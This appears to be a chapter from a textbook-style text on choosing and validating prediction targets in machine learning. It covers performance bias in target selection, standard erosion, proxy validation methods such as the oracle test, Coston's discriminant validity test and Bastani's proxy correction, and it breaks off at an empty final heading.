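People who can see how well a model predicts each possible target tend to favour the more predictable ones, even when these fit the goal less well. Guo and colleagues call this *performance bias* and found it in the experiment behind the therapy example. Studies of working data scientists describe similar choices, but also show that giving up some relevance can be a sensible response to poor data.

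### An experiment with 55 possible targets

The researchers recruited 48 university students who had taken at least one course or tutorial in machine learning. Each participant chose a target for each of two models, one to find students to offer therapy and one to find students to offer tutoring. For each model, the target could be one of ten yes-or-no survey answers or two of them joined by "or", such as "often worries about mental health or often feels hopeless in class". This gave 55 possible targets per model, made up of ten single answers and 45 pairs.

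Software trained a simple model for each candidate target and calculated the model's sensitivity. The researchers told the students to consider both sensitivity and relevance, but didn't tell them how to balance the two. The researchers measured relevance by using a language model to compare the wording of each target with that of the goal.

The software came in four versions, and each student used two of them:

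- *No list*: students built targets by hand and saw only how well the model performed.
- *Relevance list*: the software ranked all candidates by relevance score, and students had to click on one to see its sensitivity.
- *Performance list*: the software ranked all candidates by sensitivity and showed no relevance score.
- *Combined list*: the software showed both figures and put the *Pareto front* at the top. A candidate is on the front if no other candidate is better on one measure without being worse on the other.

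The table compares the students' final choices. It uses Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Sensitivity | Relevance, by text similarity | Relevance, by the students' own judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance list against relevance list | 0.84 higher | 1.33 lower | 0.78 lower |
| Performance list against combined list | 1.13 higher | 1.34 lower | 0.84 lower |
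| No list against combined list | 0.84 higher | 1.16 lower | 0.75 lower |

These differences are large. If relevance scores are roughly normal, a gap of 1.34 means the average choice with the combined list was more relevant than about 91% of choices with the performance list.

Students who had no list also chose less relevant targets, even though the only thing pushing them towards performance was the figures shown after each attempt. An earlier 20-person study by Guo and colleagues could not have shown this because it compared only a relevance-first and a performance-first approach. Its participants worked faster with the performance-first approach but favoured targets that fitted the goal badly.

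The software also recorded which candidates the students examined. With no list, they typically began with relevant targets and gradually moved towards those with higher sensitivity. With the relevance list, they moved in the same direction but stayed among more relevant candidates. With the performance list, they moved towards more relevant targets but remained among those with high sensitivity. Students with the combined list searched the least, examining an average of 8.5 different candidates, compared with 14.8 with no list and 20 with the relevance list.

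Afterwards, whichever version they had used, the students rated their final choices "moderately relevant" on average and were about equally satisfied and confident. Those who had chosen less relevant targets therefore seem not to have noticed. One student who used the performance list switched after seeing that other targets had higher sensitivity, and then thought of reasons why those targets might be relevant. Six students said they felt more in control with no list, even though that version also led to less relevant choices.

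### How far to trust the experiment

The researchers built the conflict between relevance and performance into the tasks. For the therapy task, they selected survey answers so that the relevant ones were harder to predict. For the tutoring task, they reused the same data under new names and gave the most relevant name to the answer the model predicted worst. The experiment therefore shows what people do when the two goals conflict, but not how often this happens.

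The relevance score is itself a proxy. To check it, the researchers asked four other students which of two targets was more relevant, for 30 pairs in each task. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The score matched the students' choices about as well as they matched each other's for therapy (0.44 against 0.45), and better for tutoring (0.64 against 0.49). But the students' choices are a rather uncertain standard, since a kappa of 0.45 means that two people agree on only about 73% of pairs if they would agree on half by chance.

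Two of the four versions displayed the score that the researchers later used to grade the choices, so a participant could do well simply by following it. The last column of the table is a fairer test because it uses judgements participants made before choosing a target. The differences there are smaller, and the one between no list and the combined list could be due to chance (p = 0.066). The evidence that a ranking by performance leads people to choose poor targets is therefore stronger than the evidence that they choose poor targets without one.

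The researchers assigned the versions at random, so differences in the students' values are unlikely to explain why one version led to less relevant choices than another. The students' ratings also suggest that they didn't knowingly trade relevance for sensitivity. Nobody had told them how much weight to give relevance, so they might have had good reasons to prefer higher sensitivity, but it is of little use if the target is wrong.

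Guo and colleagues acknowledge that professionals may be harder to sway than students because they have a clearer idea of what makes a model useful. But a tool's suggestions can still sway experts. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) cites a randomised study by Anthropic in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been told to favour. Because that study tested whether experts follow a recommendation, it doesn't show whether they drift towards high performance figures on their own.

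### How a company's target moved away from its goal

In a real project, the target can change several times before anyone has a working model. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe a case that one of them observed while working for six months on the data science team of a large American internet company. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. It hoped to keep dealers as customers by improving the "quality" of these leads.

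The staff turned this goal into a prediction task in several steps:

1. They agreed that a good lead brings the dealer business, which meant someone the dealer could finance.
2. Dealers had different rules, so the team planned to predict which dealer would finance each person. But few dealers shared their decisions with CarCorp.
3. Market research suggested that people with a credit score above 500 were much more likely to get a loan. The team therefore tried to predict whether a person's score was above 500.

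CarCorp had credit scores for only about 10% of its leads, and only as rough ranges. Many people fell in the range from 476 to 525, which includes scores on both sides of the cut-off. For these people, the best model was only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. Free tax data didn't help. The team considered buying commercial data, but couldn't tell whether it would improve the model until they bought it. The company eventually halted the project.

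Each step was reasonable, but the losses in relevance can add up. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 between quality and financing, between financing and a dealer's decision, and between that decision and the credit score. If these correlations multiply along the chain, the credit score has a correlation of only 0.51 with quality. Even perfect predictions of the credit score would then have the same correlation with quality.

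A business analyst later attributed the project's failure to the difficulty of telling different kinds of bad credit apart, and no longer mentioned the difficulty of defining a good lead. Passi and Barocas call such a goal "elastic" because people still recognise it as the same goal after its practical meaning has changed.

Under the second formulation, a borrower with a score of 480 could still reach a dealer who lent to such people, whereas under the third, CarCorp might never pass on that borrower's details. But the second would also have copied the dealers' past preferences, including any unfair ones, so it wasn't clearly better. The staff did not explicitly discuss these consequences. The available data, the cost of more data and the demands of the business influenced the target much more.

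### Firm standards for performance, flexible ones for relevance

The interviews by Guerdan and colleagues cover a wider range of projects. The 15 data scientists described past projects and chose a target for an imaginary one. They judged a target by five criteria:

- validity, which roughly corresponds to relevance
- predictive performance
- simplicity, since a complicated target is hard to explain and maintain
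- portability, or whether other schools and hospitals record the same data
- the resources it requires

The criteria for choosing a target often conflict. One data scientist had a sophisticated measure of student engagement that combined several outcomes. Engineers and product managers distrusted it when it contradicted their belief that a new feature worked, so the data scientist used a single, simpler outcome instead.

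When a target fell short, the data scientists used five strategies to improve it.

| Strategy | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Piggybacking | Reusing a choice from an earlier project | Predicting whether a student's college grade average will exceed 3.0, because other admissions teams did |
| Composing | Combining several outcomes | Measuring "academic work ethic" by comparing students' grades with what their test scores would suggest |
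| Swapping | Replacing the target with another outcome | Predicting kidney function instead of heart disease |
| Bridging | Using a cheap measure and checking it against a better one | Estimating reading ability from an early online lesson, and checking the estimates against the few available test scores |
| Refining | Adjusting the definition of the target | Revising the definition of an animal disease with a vet, 20 to 30 times |

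These strategies can make a target more relevant. The work-ethic measure was meant to capture something that grades alone did not, and the data scientist later noticed that students who scored low on it were more willing to copy homework. This evidence is weak because it comes from one teacher's class, and a gap between test scores and grades could also reflect illness or a part-time job.

Piggybacking on an established measure can go wrong when the new setting differs from the old one. A team that built an automatic essay marker with a six-point scale adopted its field's usual accuracy measure. The model that did best on this measure almost never gave a six. Some students submitted 30 to 60 versions of an essay trying to get a perfect score, and the team had to switch to a different measure.

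The data scientists applied most of their standards flexibly, but several set firm cut-offs for performance. One used an AUC of 0.7 to decide whether a project should go ahead. That cut-off would rule out a highly relevant target with an AUC of 0.69 but allow a much less relevant one with an AUC of 0.71. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that data scientists set firm rules for performance because it can be expressed as a single number, whereas judging validity requires several kinds of evidence.

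If one standard is fixed and the other is flexible, developers will tend to lower the flexible one as they make revisions. Guerdan and colleagues call this *standard erosion*. They found signs of it in several projects, where data scientists accepted weaker validity in exchange for better performance or a simpler target.

One data scientist was building a model to predict health complications in people with diabetes. The original target was a heart condition, but it was hard to predict, so the data scientist switched to a measure of kidney function, which was closely related to the biological measurements available as features.

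Kidney damage is a complication of diabetes, so the new target had some relevance. But the features included kidney measurements that closely resembled the target's definition. The model may have performed well largely because the features and the target contained similar information, rather than because it could predict a patient's decline. The data scientist accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a new prediction method, but said the problem would matter more if doctors were going to use the model.

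Another data scientist abandoned a project even though the model performed well. The model was meant to find patients in a general clinic who might have coeliac disease, and it predicted the results of past tests accurately. But doctors had ordered those tests only for patients who already seemed ill, so the results provided little information about everyone else. The team looked for a workaround and found none. The project would have passed a rule based on AUC alone, but it ended because one person knew enough about how the data were produced to spot the problem. That person learned only afterwards that biostatisticians had methods suited to it.

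### Published tools with a known flaw

Other developers have continued after finding that their target didn't match the goal. In *Burying the Lead* (2025), Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues examined ten papers about tools that use the text of health records to support doctors' decisions. For each paper, they worked out from the stated clinical goal what the model ought to predict, then compared this with the model's actual target. They found a clear mismatch in three of the ten.

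| Clinical goal | Actual target | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sort referrals to ear, nose and throat specialists by the hospital's criteria | The priority that staff gave to past referrals | Staff had not always followed the criteria |
| Detect depression early in patients receiving cancer treatment | Recorded cases of depression | Cases that nobody diagnosed, although underdiagnosis was the reason for the tool |
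| Find the best treatment for low back pain | The treatment to which each patient was referred | Whether the treatment worked |

The developers of all three tools discussed the problem in their papers. They kept the flawed target because better data were unavailable or would have taken too much work to create. They justified this by pointing to other goals the data could still support. The referral tool could save time even if it repeated old mistakes. The back-pain team could test whether adding text from health records improved predictions, since that comparison only requires both models to have the same target. But if the text mainly helps to predict doctors' habits, the improvement may disappear when the target is changed to the best treatment.

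Readers could easily miss the flaws because the papers' short summaries left them out. The back-pain paper's summary referred to "suggesting optimal treatments for individual patients", which the model could not do. The other two summaries were accurate but omitted the limits of the target. One described a model that identified cancer patients at risk of depression, without mentioning that it had learned only from diagnosed cases.

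Three in ten is not a reliable estimate of how common such targets are. Even if the papers were a random sample of clinical tools, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Kernahan and colleagues also relied on what developers disclosed, so they were more likely to count a paper among the other seven if its team hadn't noticed that its target was flawed. This may partly explain why all three teams knew about the problem.

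### When a language model writes the code

Developers can now ask a large language model to choose a target and write the code. Zhang and Coston tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks in child welfare, healthcare and employment. The goal was to predict what would happen to a person without help, such as whether a child would come to harm if nobody investigated. Some people in the data had received help, so a predictive model trained on everyone could give a low risk score to the people whom help protects.

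One remedy is to train only on people who did not receive help. This works if the recorded features account for the relevant differences between people who did and didn't receive help, and if the data contain enough unhelped people who resemble those who were helped. The table shows how often the code used a suitable method when the prompt gave no hint.

| Setting | Six earlier models | Five newer models |
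|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0% | 23% |
| Healthcare | 0% | 2% |
| Employment | 20% | 78% |

The figure rose to 99–100% when the prompt specified the target, the necessary assumption and the method. A simple description of how past decisions affected the outcomes was usually enough for the newer models.

The written explanations often mentioned the problem when the code didn't deal with it. This happened in 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses without a hint. A developer who read the explanation and trusted the code would be in much the same position as the three clinical teams, with a documented flaw still in the model. The study tested only how language models handle the effects of past decisions, so it does not show whether they favour predictable targets over relevant ones.

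### What each kind of study can show

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Whether displaying performance or relevance changes people's choices | How professionals choose when their own project is at stake |
| Interviews | The reasons and strategies behind many different projects | Decisions that people have forgotten or remember too favourably |
| Review of papers | What developers admitted, and what they told readers in the summary | Abandoned projects and flaws that nobody noticed |
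| Ethnography | How a target changed as the work went on, even in a project that failed | Whether other companies work in the same way |

None of these studies shows how often developers choose a less relevant target because it is easier to predict, but they suggest that performance bias only partly explains poor targets. CarCorp gave up on predicting dealers' decisions because it lacked the data, and the three clinical teams used flawed targets for the same reason. But in the diabetes project, the data scientist changed the target because the model performed poorly. The experiment couldn't show the effect of missing data, since every candidate target was already in the dataset.

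Only the experiment can separate the effect of the display from other influences on a project. It suggests a simple precaution: showing an estimate of relevance next to every performance figure. But an estimate based on wording would not have revealed the flaw in the health-cost model, because "cost of care" and "need for care" are similar phrases.

### When is it reasonable to settle for less relevance?

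A less relevant target can produce a more useful model if it is easier to predict. Suppose a team's target has a relevance of 0.9 but a performance of only 0.2. Under the product rule, the model's correlation with the intended outcome is 0.18. Switching to a target with a relevance of 0.7 and a performance of 0.5 raises the correlation to 0.35. Under this rule, any switch that doubles performance raises the correlation as long as relevance falls by less than half. The same reasoning can justify a shorter warning time for sepsis.

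A team that switches to a more predictable target can measure the gain in performance but usually has to guess the loss in relevance. If performance rose from 0.2 to 0.6 while relevance fell from 0.9 to 0.3, the correlation with the intended outcome, taken here as the product of the two, would stay at 0.18. The test report would show that performance had tripled, although the model was no more useful than before.

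Guerdan and colleagues defend adapting a target to the data at hand, which they call *bricolage*. New measurements have drawbacks even when they are possible. The data scientist who estimated reading ability from an online lesson didn't want to take more teaching time for tests. The estimates were used only to check whether changes to a learning platform helped weaker readers, and the data scientist would have demanded stronger evidence for university admissions.

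Kernahan and colleagues worry more about what happens to the original goal. A hospital that automates its referrals with a model that copies old decisions may save time but lose the chance to improve those decisions. The tool can also make the old standard harder to change, even if the team defends it as better than nothing. The clinical problem is then still unsolved when the people who set out to solve it have moved on.

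A low-stakes purpose justifies a rough target only if later users know what that purpose was. The diabetes model was acceptable as a demonstration of a method, but a hospital could mistake it for a model that predicts complications in general. The summaries of the three clinical papers show how easily readers can miss such a limit.

The two groups disagree about where to begin. Kernahan and colleagues want the clinical goal to determine which data developers collect. Guerdan and colleagues think teams often discover what is feasible only by working with the data, and oppose requiring teams to fix the target before training a model. But both groups recommend that teams decide in advance what would count as good enough. A team could set a minimum for relevance as well as for AUC, and agree to stop if no target meets both.

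A minimum for relevance is only useful if the team can tell whether a target meets it. Formal tests of validity can help, and so can bridging, which needs better measurements for only some cases. In the reading project, the data scientist could check the proxy measure against test scores from the few schools that had them before using it everywhere else.

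## How can an evaluator check that the target is the right one?

An evaluator can find many faults in a target without data, by writing down the ideal target and comparing it with the one in use. Other checks need only outcomes already recorded. The most demanding checks require new measurements of the intended outcome.

### Write down the ideal target

The target's definition has to be specific enough for an evaluator to see where it differs from the outcome of interest. *Addressing Threats to Validity in Supervised Machine Learning* (Anglin, 2025) gives the example of researchers who wanted to predict which students would drop out of college. Students often leave for a while and intend to return, so it was hard to say who had dropped out. The researchers chose to predict graduation instead, and defined it as earning any college-level credential within six years. From this definition, an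 evaluator can see whom the target misclassifies, such as a student who graduates in the seventh year.

When people supply the labels, they need a definition too. Anglin describes a project on whether teachers ask "authentic" questions, meaning questions whose answers the teacher does not presuppose. The project's labelling instructions are 74 pages long and cover ambiguous cases such as "What else?".

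The evaluator can then apply the "oracle test" by imagining a model that predicts the target perfectly and asking what concerns would remain. Such a model has a performance of 1, so its correlation with the intended outcome equals the target's relevance, and any remaining problem must come from the target or from how people use the predictions. Guerdan and colleagues recommend the test in *Ground(less) Truth* and credit it to Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018), in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*.

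Chouldechova and four colleagues applied the test to child welfare. Since 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has helped staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. *Algorithm sensitive to child injury risk*, an article from Auckland University of Technology, reports that the tool's developers trained it to predict whether the authorities would remove a child from home. Three of the five researchers worked at that university.

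An oracle for this target would predict exactly which children the county was going to remove. It would still give a low score to a child who suffered serious neglect but stayed at home. It would also give a low score to a child whose family stayed together only because the county stepped in, although the developers wanted to measure the risk before any help. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* adds that, in some cases, a caseworker's opinion may account for most of the variation in which children are removed. A perfect prediction of removal would then largely be a prediction of caseworkers' opinions.

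The oracle test takes little effort, but it finds only the problems that someone on the team can think of. A team without a social worker might not know how much removals depend on the caseworker.

### Four kinds of evidence

Psychologists divide construct validity into several parts, and a target can fail on each in a different way. The examples use the university office that wants to offer students therapy.

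| Kind of validity | What the evaluator checks | What would count against the model |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether the target covers the important parts of the intended outcome and little else | The target asks about worry but not about sleep, self-harm or hopelessness |
| Convergent | Whether the target agrees with other measures of the same thing | Students' answers barely correlate with a clinician's questionnaire |
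| Discriminant | Whether the target is distinct from measures of other things | The score finds students with chronic pain better than it finds students in distress |
| Predictive | Whether the target forecasts events that the intended outcome should lead to | High-scoring students are no more likely than others to need crisis care later |

An evaluator can judge content validity from the definitions alone. For example, a British government department built a model to find fraudulent benefit claims, but its target was any inaccuracy in a claim. Fraud requires intent, so the target wrongly included honest mistakes.

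The other three kinds of evidence need data on at least one further outcome. In one such check, which Guerdan and colleagues call *outcome cross-validation*, developers train a model on one proxy and test it on several others that experts consider reasonable. A child-welfare agency, for example, may record confirmed allegations, repeat reports, placements in foster care and hospital stays. Obermeyer and colleagues similarly compared models trained on costs with models trained on illness.

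A poor result in this check doesn't show whether the target is wrong or the predictions are bad, because either can make a model fail to predict a second outcome. If the data contain both the target and the second outcome for the same people, the evaluator should also correlate the two directly, which tests the target without involving the model.

With three recorded outcomes, the evaluator can even estimate relevance without observing the intended outcome, under one strong assumption. Suppose each outcome reflects Y* plus its own error, and the three errors are unrelated to Y* and to each other. The correlation between any two outcomes is then the product of their relevances. Solving the three equations gives the relevance of the first outcome:

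r(Y₁,Y*) = √[r(Y₁,Y₂) × r(Y₁,Y₃) / r(Y₂,Y₃)]

If the three correlations are 0.42, 0.35 and 0.30, the first outcome has a relevance of √(0.42 × 0.35 / 0.30) = 0.7. The other two have relevances of 0.6 and 0.5. Guerdan and colleagues list a related method, latent class analysis, for categorical outcomes. It also assumes that the outcomes are unrelated among people with the same Y*.

The assumption fails when the outcomes share an error. A patient's medical costs, number of appointments and number of recorded diagnoses all depend on how easily that patient can see a doctor. The formula might give each a relevance of 0.9, but that would be its relevance to access to care rather than to need. Agreement between measures is therefore stronger evidence when they come from different sources.

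### A statistical test for the wrong outcome

A model may be predicting something it shouldn't, such as an applicant's race. In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Amanda Coston proposes that a model should predict acceptable proxies for its intended outcome better than it predicts an *impermissible proxy* like this. A correlation with race isn't enough to show that the target is wrong, because a valid score may correlate with race when the intended outcome differs between groups. A proxy can be impermissible for ethical reasons, as race is, or for practical ones. For instance, a tool meant to detect depression shouldn't mainly detect chronic pain, which needs different treatment.

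The test applies to finished models and yes-or-no outcomes:

1. The evaluator chooses one or more acceptable proxies and an impermissible one. For a law school, the acceptable proxies might be grades and passing the bar exam, the licensing test for lawyers.
2. On one part of the data, the evaluator recalibrates the score separately for each outcome. This means fitting a curve that turns each score into a probability of that outcome.
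3. On another part, the evaluator calculates how wrong each probability was for each person. One measure is *log loss*, −ln(p), where p is the probability given to what actually happened. It is 0.11 if p was 0.9 and 2.3 if p was 0.1.
4. With a single acceptable proxy, the evaluator tests whether the losses on the impermissible proxy tend to be higher. With several, the evaluator ranks the losses within each person, from lowest to highest, and averages the rank of the impermissible proxy. For three acceptable proxies, the average would be 2.5 if all four outcomes were interchangeable.
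5. If the impermissible proxy does worse than chance alone would explain, the verdict is "discriminant". Otherwise it is "indiscriminant".

A "discriminant" verdict is informative because the procedure is meant to return it at most 5% of the time when the model predicts the impermissible outcome at least as well as the acceptable ones. An "indiscriminant" verdict is inconclusive, because the model may have failed or the sample may have been too small to show that it passed. Coston recommends collecting more data first, then reconsidering the target if the verdict persists. Adjusting the model until it passes would make the test unreliable, since enough attempts will produce a pass by luck. For the same reason, an evaluator who tests several models or impermissible proxies needs a stricter cut-off.

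Coston's definition requires a valid model to predict every acceptable proxy better than the impermissible one. The version of the test with several acceptable proxies doesn't guarantee this. If race always had the third-lowest of four losses, its average rank would be 3, above 2.5, and a large enough sample would give "discriminant" even though the model predicted race better than one of the acceptable proxies. An evaluator who wants that guarantee should compare race with each acceptable proxy separately.

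### The law-school results

Coston tried the test on data about American law students. The model used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median.

| Outcome | Correlation with the score | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| First-year grades (the model's target) | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Grades over the whole course | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| Passing the bar exam | 0.29 | 0.76 |
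| Race (white or not) | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| Gender | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The model was judged "discriminant" for gender but "indiscriminant" for race, because it predicted race better than anything it was supposed to predict. Race had the lowest of the four losses for 91% of students and the highest for 5%.

Two more models used *adversarial training*, in which a second model learns to predict race or gender from the first model's internal calculations, and the first learns to make this harder. The version aimed at race had a correlation of 0.10 with race and 0.16 with first-year grades, but it was still classed as "indiscriminant" for race. Without recalibration, both this model and the original would have passed.

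### Does the race verdict reflect skew?

About 93% of the students in the data were white, so even a score that is pure noise can appear to predict race better than grades. After recalibration, such a score gives every student a 93% chance of being white and a 50% chance of having above-median grades. Its average log loss is then 0.25 for race and 0.69 for grades.

The same problem affects the ranking. For a white student, the useless score has a loss of −ln(0.93), or 0.07, on race, which is lower than its losses on grades. It is also lower than the loss on the bar exam if fewer than 93% of students passed. Race would then have the lowest loss for every white student, or 93% of the sample, and the highest for most or all of the others. The reported figures of 91% and 5% are therefore close to what the useless score would produce.

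Coston argues that recalibration removes the effect of different base rates, so that the comparison reflects how informative the score is about each outcome. Recalibration does stop the model from being penalised for predicting 50% when the true rate is 93%. But a lopsided outcome still has a lower loss than a balanced one even if the score is uninformative about both, and the paper doesn't address this.

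One of its own results shows the problem. Coston also tested family income, counting the top category (about 8% of applicants) as high income. The score hardly predicted high income, with an AUC of 0.54 compared with 0.65 for grades. Yet income had a lower loss than grades for 92% of applicants, about the share without a high income, and the conclusion was the same as for race.

An evaluator can allow for skew by comparing each loss with the loss from guessing the base rate for everyone. The paper reports enough to do this roughly with squared error. A model trained on bar results had a squared error of 0.045 in predicting race. Guessing the base rate would give 0.065 if 93% of the sample were white, or 0.056 if 94% were, and the paper mentions both percentages. The model therefore removed between a fifth and a third of the base-rate error. The original model removed only about 5% of that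 error on first-year grades, the outcome it was trained to predict.

The ordinary models therefore seem to reveal more about race than about grades. The AUC of 0.89 supports this because it doesn't depend on the base rate, and the test's result adds little to that evidence. The skew matters more for the model trained to hide race. Its AUC was 0.64 for race and between 0.60 and 0.65 for the three acceptable proxies, which is too close to rank them without a fairer comparison.

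Even the AUC of 0.89 should be interpreted with care. The dataset lacks some applicants' records, particularly those of non-white applicants. Grades also depend on which school a student attended. If students with high test scores go to schools with stronger classmates, the scores will predict first-year grades less well than they predict ability.

Skew can also help a bad model pass. If the acceptable proxy is lopsided and the impermissible one is evenly split, a score of pure noise will have a lower loss on the acceptable proxy. Skew doesn't seem to explain the gender result, because the model also passed when Coston compared gender with first-year grades alone, and both are fairly evenly split.

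### The criminal-justice results

Coston next tested COMPAS, a commercial risk score, on defendants in Broward County, Florida. She used re-arrest within two years as the acceptable proxy, although she stresses that it is a poor measure of re-offending. The impermissible proxies were being under 25 and being Black. A court may have good reason to consider age, but a risk score should provide more information than whether a defendant is young.

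The AUC was 0.70 for re-arrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being Black. The verdict for age was "indiscriminant", and skew could again be responsible. Even among the tenth of defendants with the highest scores, only 33% were under 25. If a quarter of all defendants were under 25, guessing the base rate would give a log loss of 0.56, compared with 0.69 for an evenly split outcome. That difference of 0.13 is close to the 0.14 by which the loss on re-arrest exceeded the loss on age.

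The p-value for race was 0.0255, just above the cut-off of 0.025 for two tests, so the verdict was "indiscriminant". But an appendix to the same paper reports a p-value near zero and the opposite verdict for what appears to be the same comparison. The result is therefore too unreliable to support a conclusion about COMPAS and race.

Even a clear pass would have shown only that the score predicted re-arrest better than race, and re-arrest might still be a poor proxy for offending. The data also included only defendants who had the chance to re-offend, whereas courts use such scores for everyone who might be released.

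### Check the score against an outcome from elsewhere

A stronger check uses an outcome that played no part in training and that different people recorded for a different purpose. *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues) applies this check to the Allegheny tool. It links the scores of children reported to the county between 2010 and 2016 with visits to the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. If removal from home, the tool's target, measured only caseworkers' opinions, children with high scores should not have had many more injuries than children with low scores.

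*Using maltreatment to predict hospitalization for injury rate*, in Contemporary Pediatrics, reports that children with high scores had abuse-related injuries at a rate of 2.0 per 1,000, compared with 0.2 per 1,000 for children with low scores. This tenfold difference is evidence of predictive validity. Scores had no link with cancer, which is evidence of discriminant validity, because cancer might have been more common among high-scoring children if they just went to hospital more often or had worse health in general.

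Vaithianathan, Rouland and Putnam-Hornstein used a similar design in an earlier New Zealand study, *Injury and Mortality Among Children Identified as at High Risk of Maltreatment*. They trained a model on confirmed maltreatment among children born in 2010. They then scored the children born in 2011, flagged the top 10%, and looked at injuries and deaths.

Injury records are an incomplete check on whether a model predicts maltreatment. *Risk of Maltreatment-Related Injury* (Lee, Gonzalez-Izquierdo and Gilbert, 2012) examined 260,294 admissions of children under five to English hospitals for fractures or head or neck injuries. Only 3.2% had a code related to maltreatment, so a count of all injuries consists mostly of other cases. A count of abuse-related injuries is more specific, but it depends on doctors recognising abuse. In *Prevalence of Injuries Among Medicaid Enrolled Infants Prior to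 Child Abuse*, 70% of the maltreated children had no recorded injury before doctors diagnosed the maltreatment. A model could therefore predict injuries well and still miss most neglect.

Hospital records are also not fully independent of the county's decisions. A doctor who suspects abuse may report it, and the report may lead to removal. If doctors suspect some families more readily than others, the hospital records and the removals will contain the same error.

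The tenfold difference shows that the score is associated with physical harm, but it does not show that removal was the best available target. To show that, the developers would have to train models on other targets, such as repeat reports, and compare them with the removal model on the same hospital records.

### Measure the intended outcome for a few cases

With a true-outcome sample, an evaluator can estimate relevance instead of guessing it. Suppose clinicians interview 300 randomly chosen students, and the model's score correlates at 0.50 with the need they find. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.41 to 0.58. That is precise enough to tell a useful model from a useless one, but not to choose between two similar models. The office can use the same interviews to estimate the relevance of any other target in its records.

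Three hundred cases are usually too few to train a model with many features, but they can correct one trained on a proxy. Bastani (2018), in *Predicting with Proxies*, proposes a method with two steps. The first fits an ordinary regression to the plentiful proxy data, which gives each feature j a weight bⱼ. The second fits new weights βⱼ to the few true outcomes by minimising

(average squared error on the true outcomes) + λ × Σ|βⱼ − bⱼ|

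The second term penalises differences between the new weights and those of the proxy model. Because it uses absolute differences, most weights keep exactly the same values, and only those with strong evidence against them change. The developer chooses λ by testing the model's predictions against true outcomes held back from the fitting.

The method assumes that only a few features relate differently to the proxy than to the true outcome. Bastani found such a case in hotel searches on the travel site Expedia, where clicks were a proxy for bookings. Nearly all of the 15 features related similarly to both, but a high price discouraged booking far more than clicking. A site that ranked hotels by predicted clicks would therefore recommend rooms that were too expensive.

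She then trained models on random samples of 10,000 search results, which had about ten times as many clicks as bookings. The two-step method closed half the gap between the best simpler method and a model trained on more than 2 million results. In about 70% of the trials, it identified price as a source of the difference.

Bastani's method can need far fewer true outcomes. If s of the d features need a different weight, the number of true outcomes needed for a useful estimate grows roughly with s² instead of d². If two features in 100 differ, that is 4 against 10,000, leaving out constants and logarithms. Two common shortcuts are to average the two separate models and to train a single model that gives extra weight to true outcomes. Bastani also proved that, in the worst case, neither shortcut improves on the better of the separate models by more than a constant factor. In a simulation where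 the differences were spread across all the features, her method did only slightly better than the second shortcut.

A developer can also use the corrected weights to find out why the proxy is wrong. In another test, Bastani adapted a diabetes model from 980 patients of larger healthcare providers to 301 patients of a smaller one. The method often changed the weight on a diagnosis of obesity. Staff had recorded that diagnosis for 5.6% of patients at the larger providers and 0.9% at the smaller one, although patients' body mass index was similar. The developer can therefore replace the diagnosis with body mass index. The "true" outcome was still a recorded diagnosis of diabetes, so the method could correct for differences between providers but not for cases that every provider missed.

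### Four levels of proxy validation at Meta

True outcomes can mislead if the sample is unrepresentative. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes how the technology company Meta first checks whether the sample is representative, then compares the proxy with the true outcome at three further levels.

| Level | Question | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Representativity | Do the cases with known true outcomes resemble the whole population? | Give more weight to under-represented cases |
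| Unit | Does the proxy match the true outcome case by case? | Recalibrate the proxy, or replace it if it ranks cases badly |
| Estimate | Does the proxy give the same overall answer, such as an average? | Correct the answer by the error found in the sample |
| Domain | Does the relationship hold in other experiments, places or periods? | Adjust for a stable difference, or report more uncertainty |

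Meta tried to measure how common scams were on a messaging platform. Experts had reviewed about 42,000 accounts, but from a queue made up largely of accounts that someone or something had flagged. They judged 31.9% to be scams. Weighted to resemble the whole platform, the figure was 3.0%. (Darmon and colleagues altered the published numbers to protect confidentiality but kept their relative sizes.)

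Even the 3.0% is uncertain, because a few ordinary accounts represent most of the platform. Suppose 95% of 1,000 reviewed accounts come from a flagged group that makes up 5% of the population. Each of the 50 ordinary accounts then gets a weight of 19, and each flagged account a weight of about 0.05. The *effective sample size* is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights, which here is only about 55.

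The three candidate proxies seemed to agree well with the experts before the researchers weighted the sample. After weighting, the proxies detected only 17% to 32% of scams, and Meta rejected all three. A standard correction could not have fixed the first proxy's estimate that 13.9% of the whole platform was scams. The correction adjusts that estimate by the average difference between the experts and the proxy in the reviewed sample. The result was 10.7%, still more than three times the weighted figure, because the correction works only if the sample is representative.

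In another case, Meta wanted to know whether experiments increased unpaid bills, which takes more than 60 days to observe. A model's early predictions were poor estimates of the size of individual outcomes. But across 27 comparisons from 22 past experiments, the predicted effects explained 82% of the variation in the actual effects, and 23 of the 27 were in the same direction as the actual ones. Meta now uses the model to decide whether an effect is positive, but not to measure its size.

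That proxy works because errors about individuals can cancel out in an average. A hospital or university choosing individuals can't rely on this, so it needs a proxy that passes at the unit level. For the same reason, a high correlation between hospitals' average need and average spending would not justify using spending to rank patients.

Darmon and colleagues describe six uses, two of which ended with every candidate rejected. In each case, Meta had some record of the outcome it cared about, even if it was slow or covered few cases. For scams, that record was an expert's judgement, so comparing candidates with it can't reveal scams that the experts also miss.

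### When nobody ever observes the intended outcome

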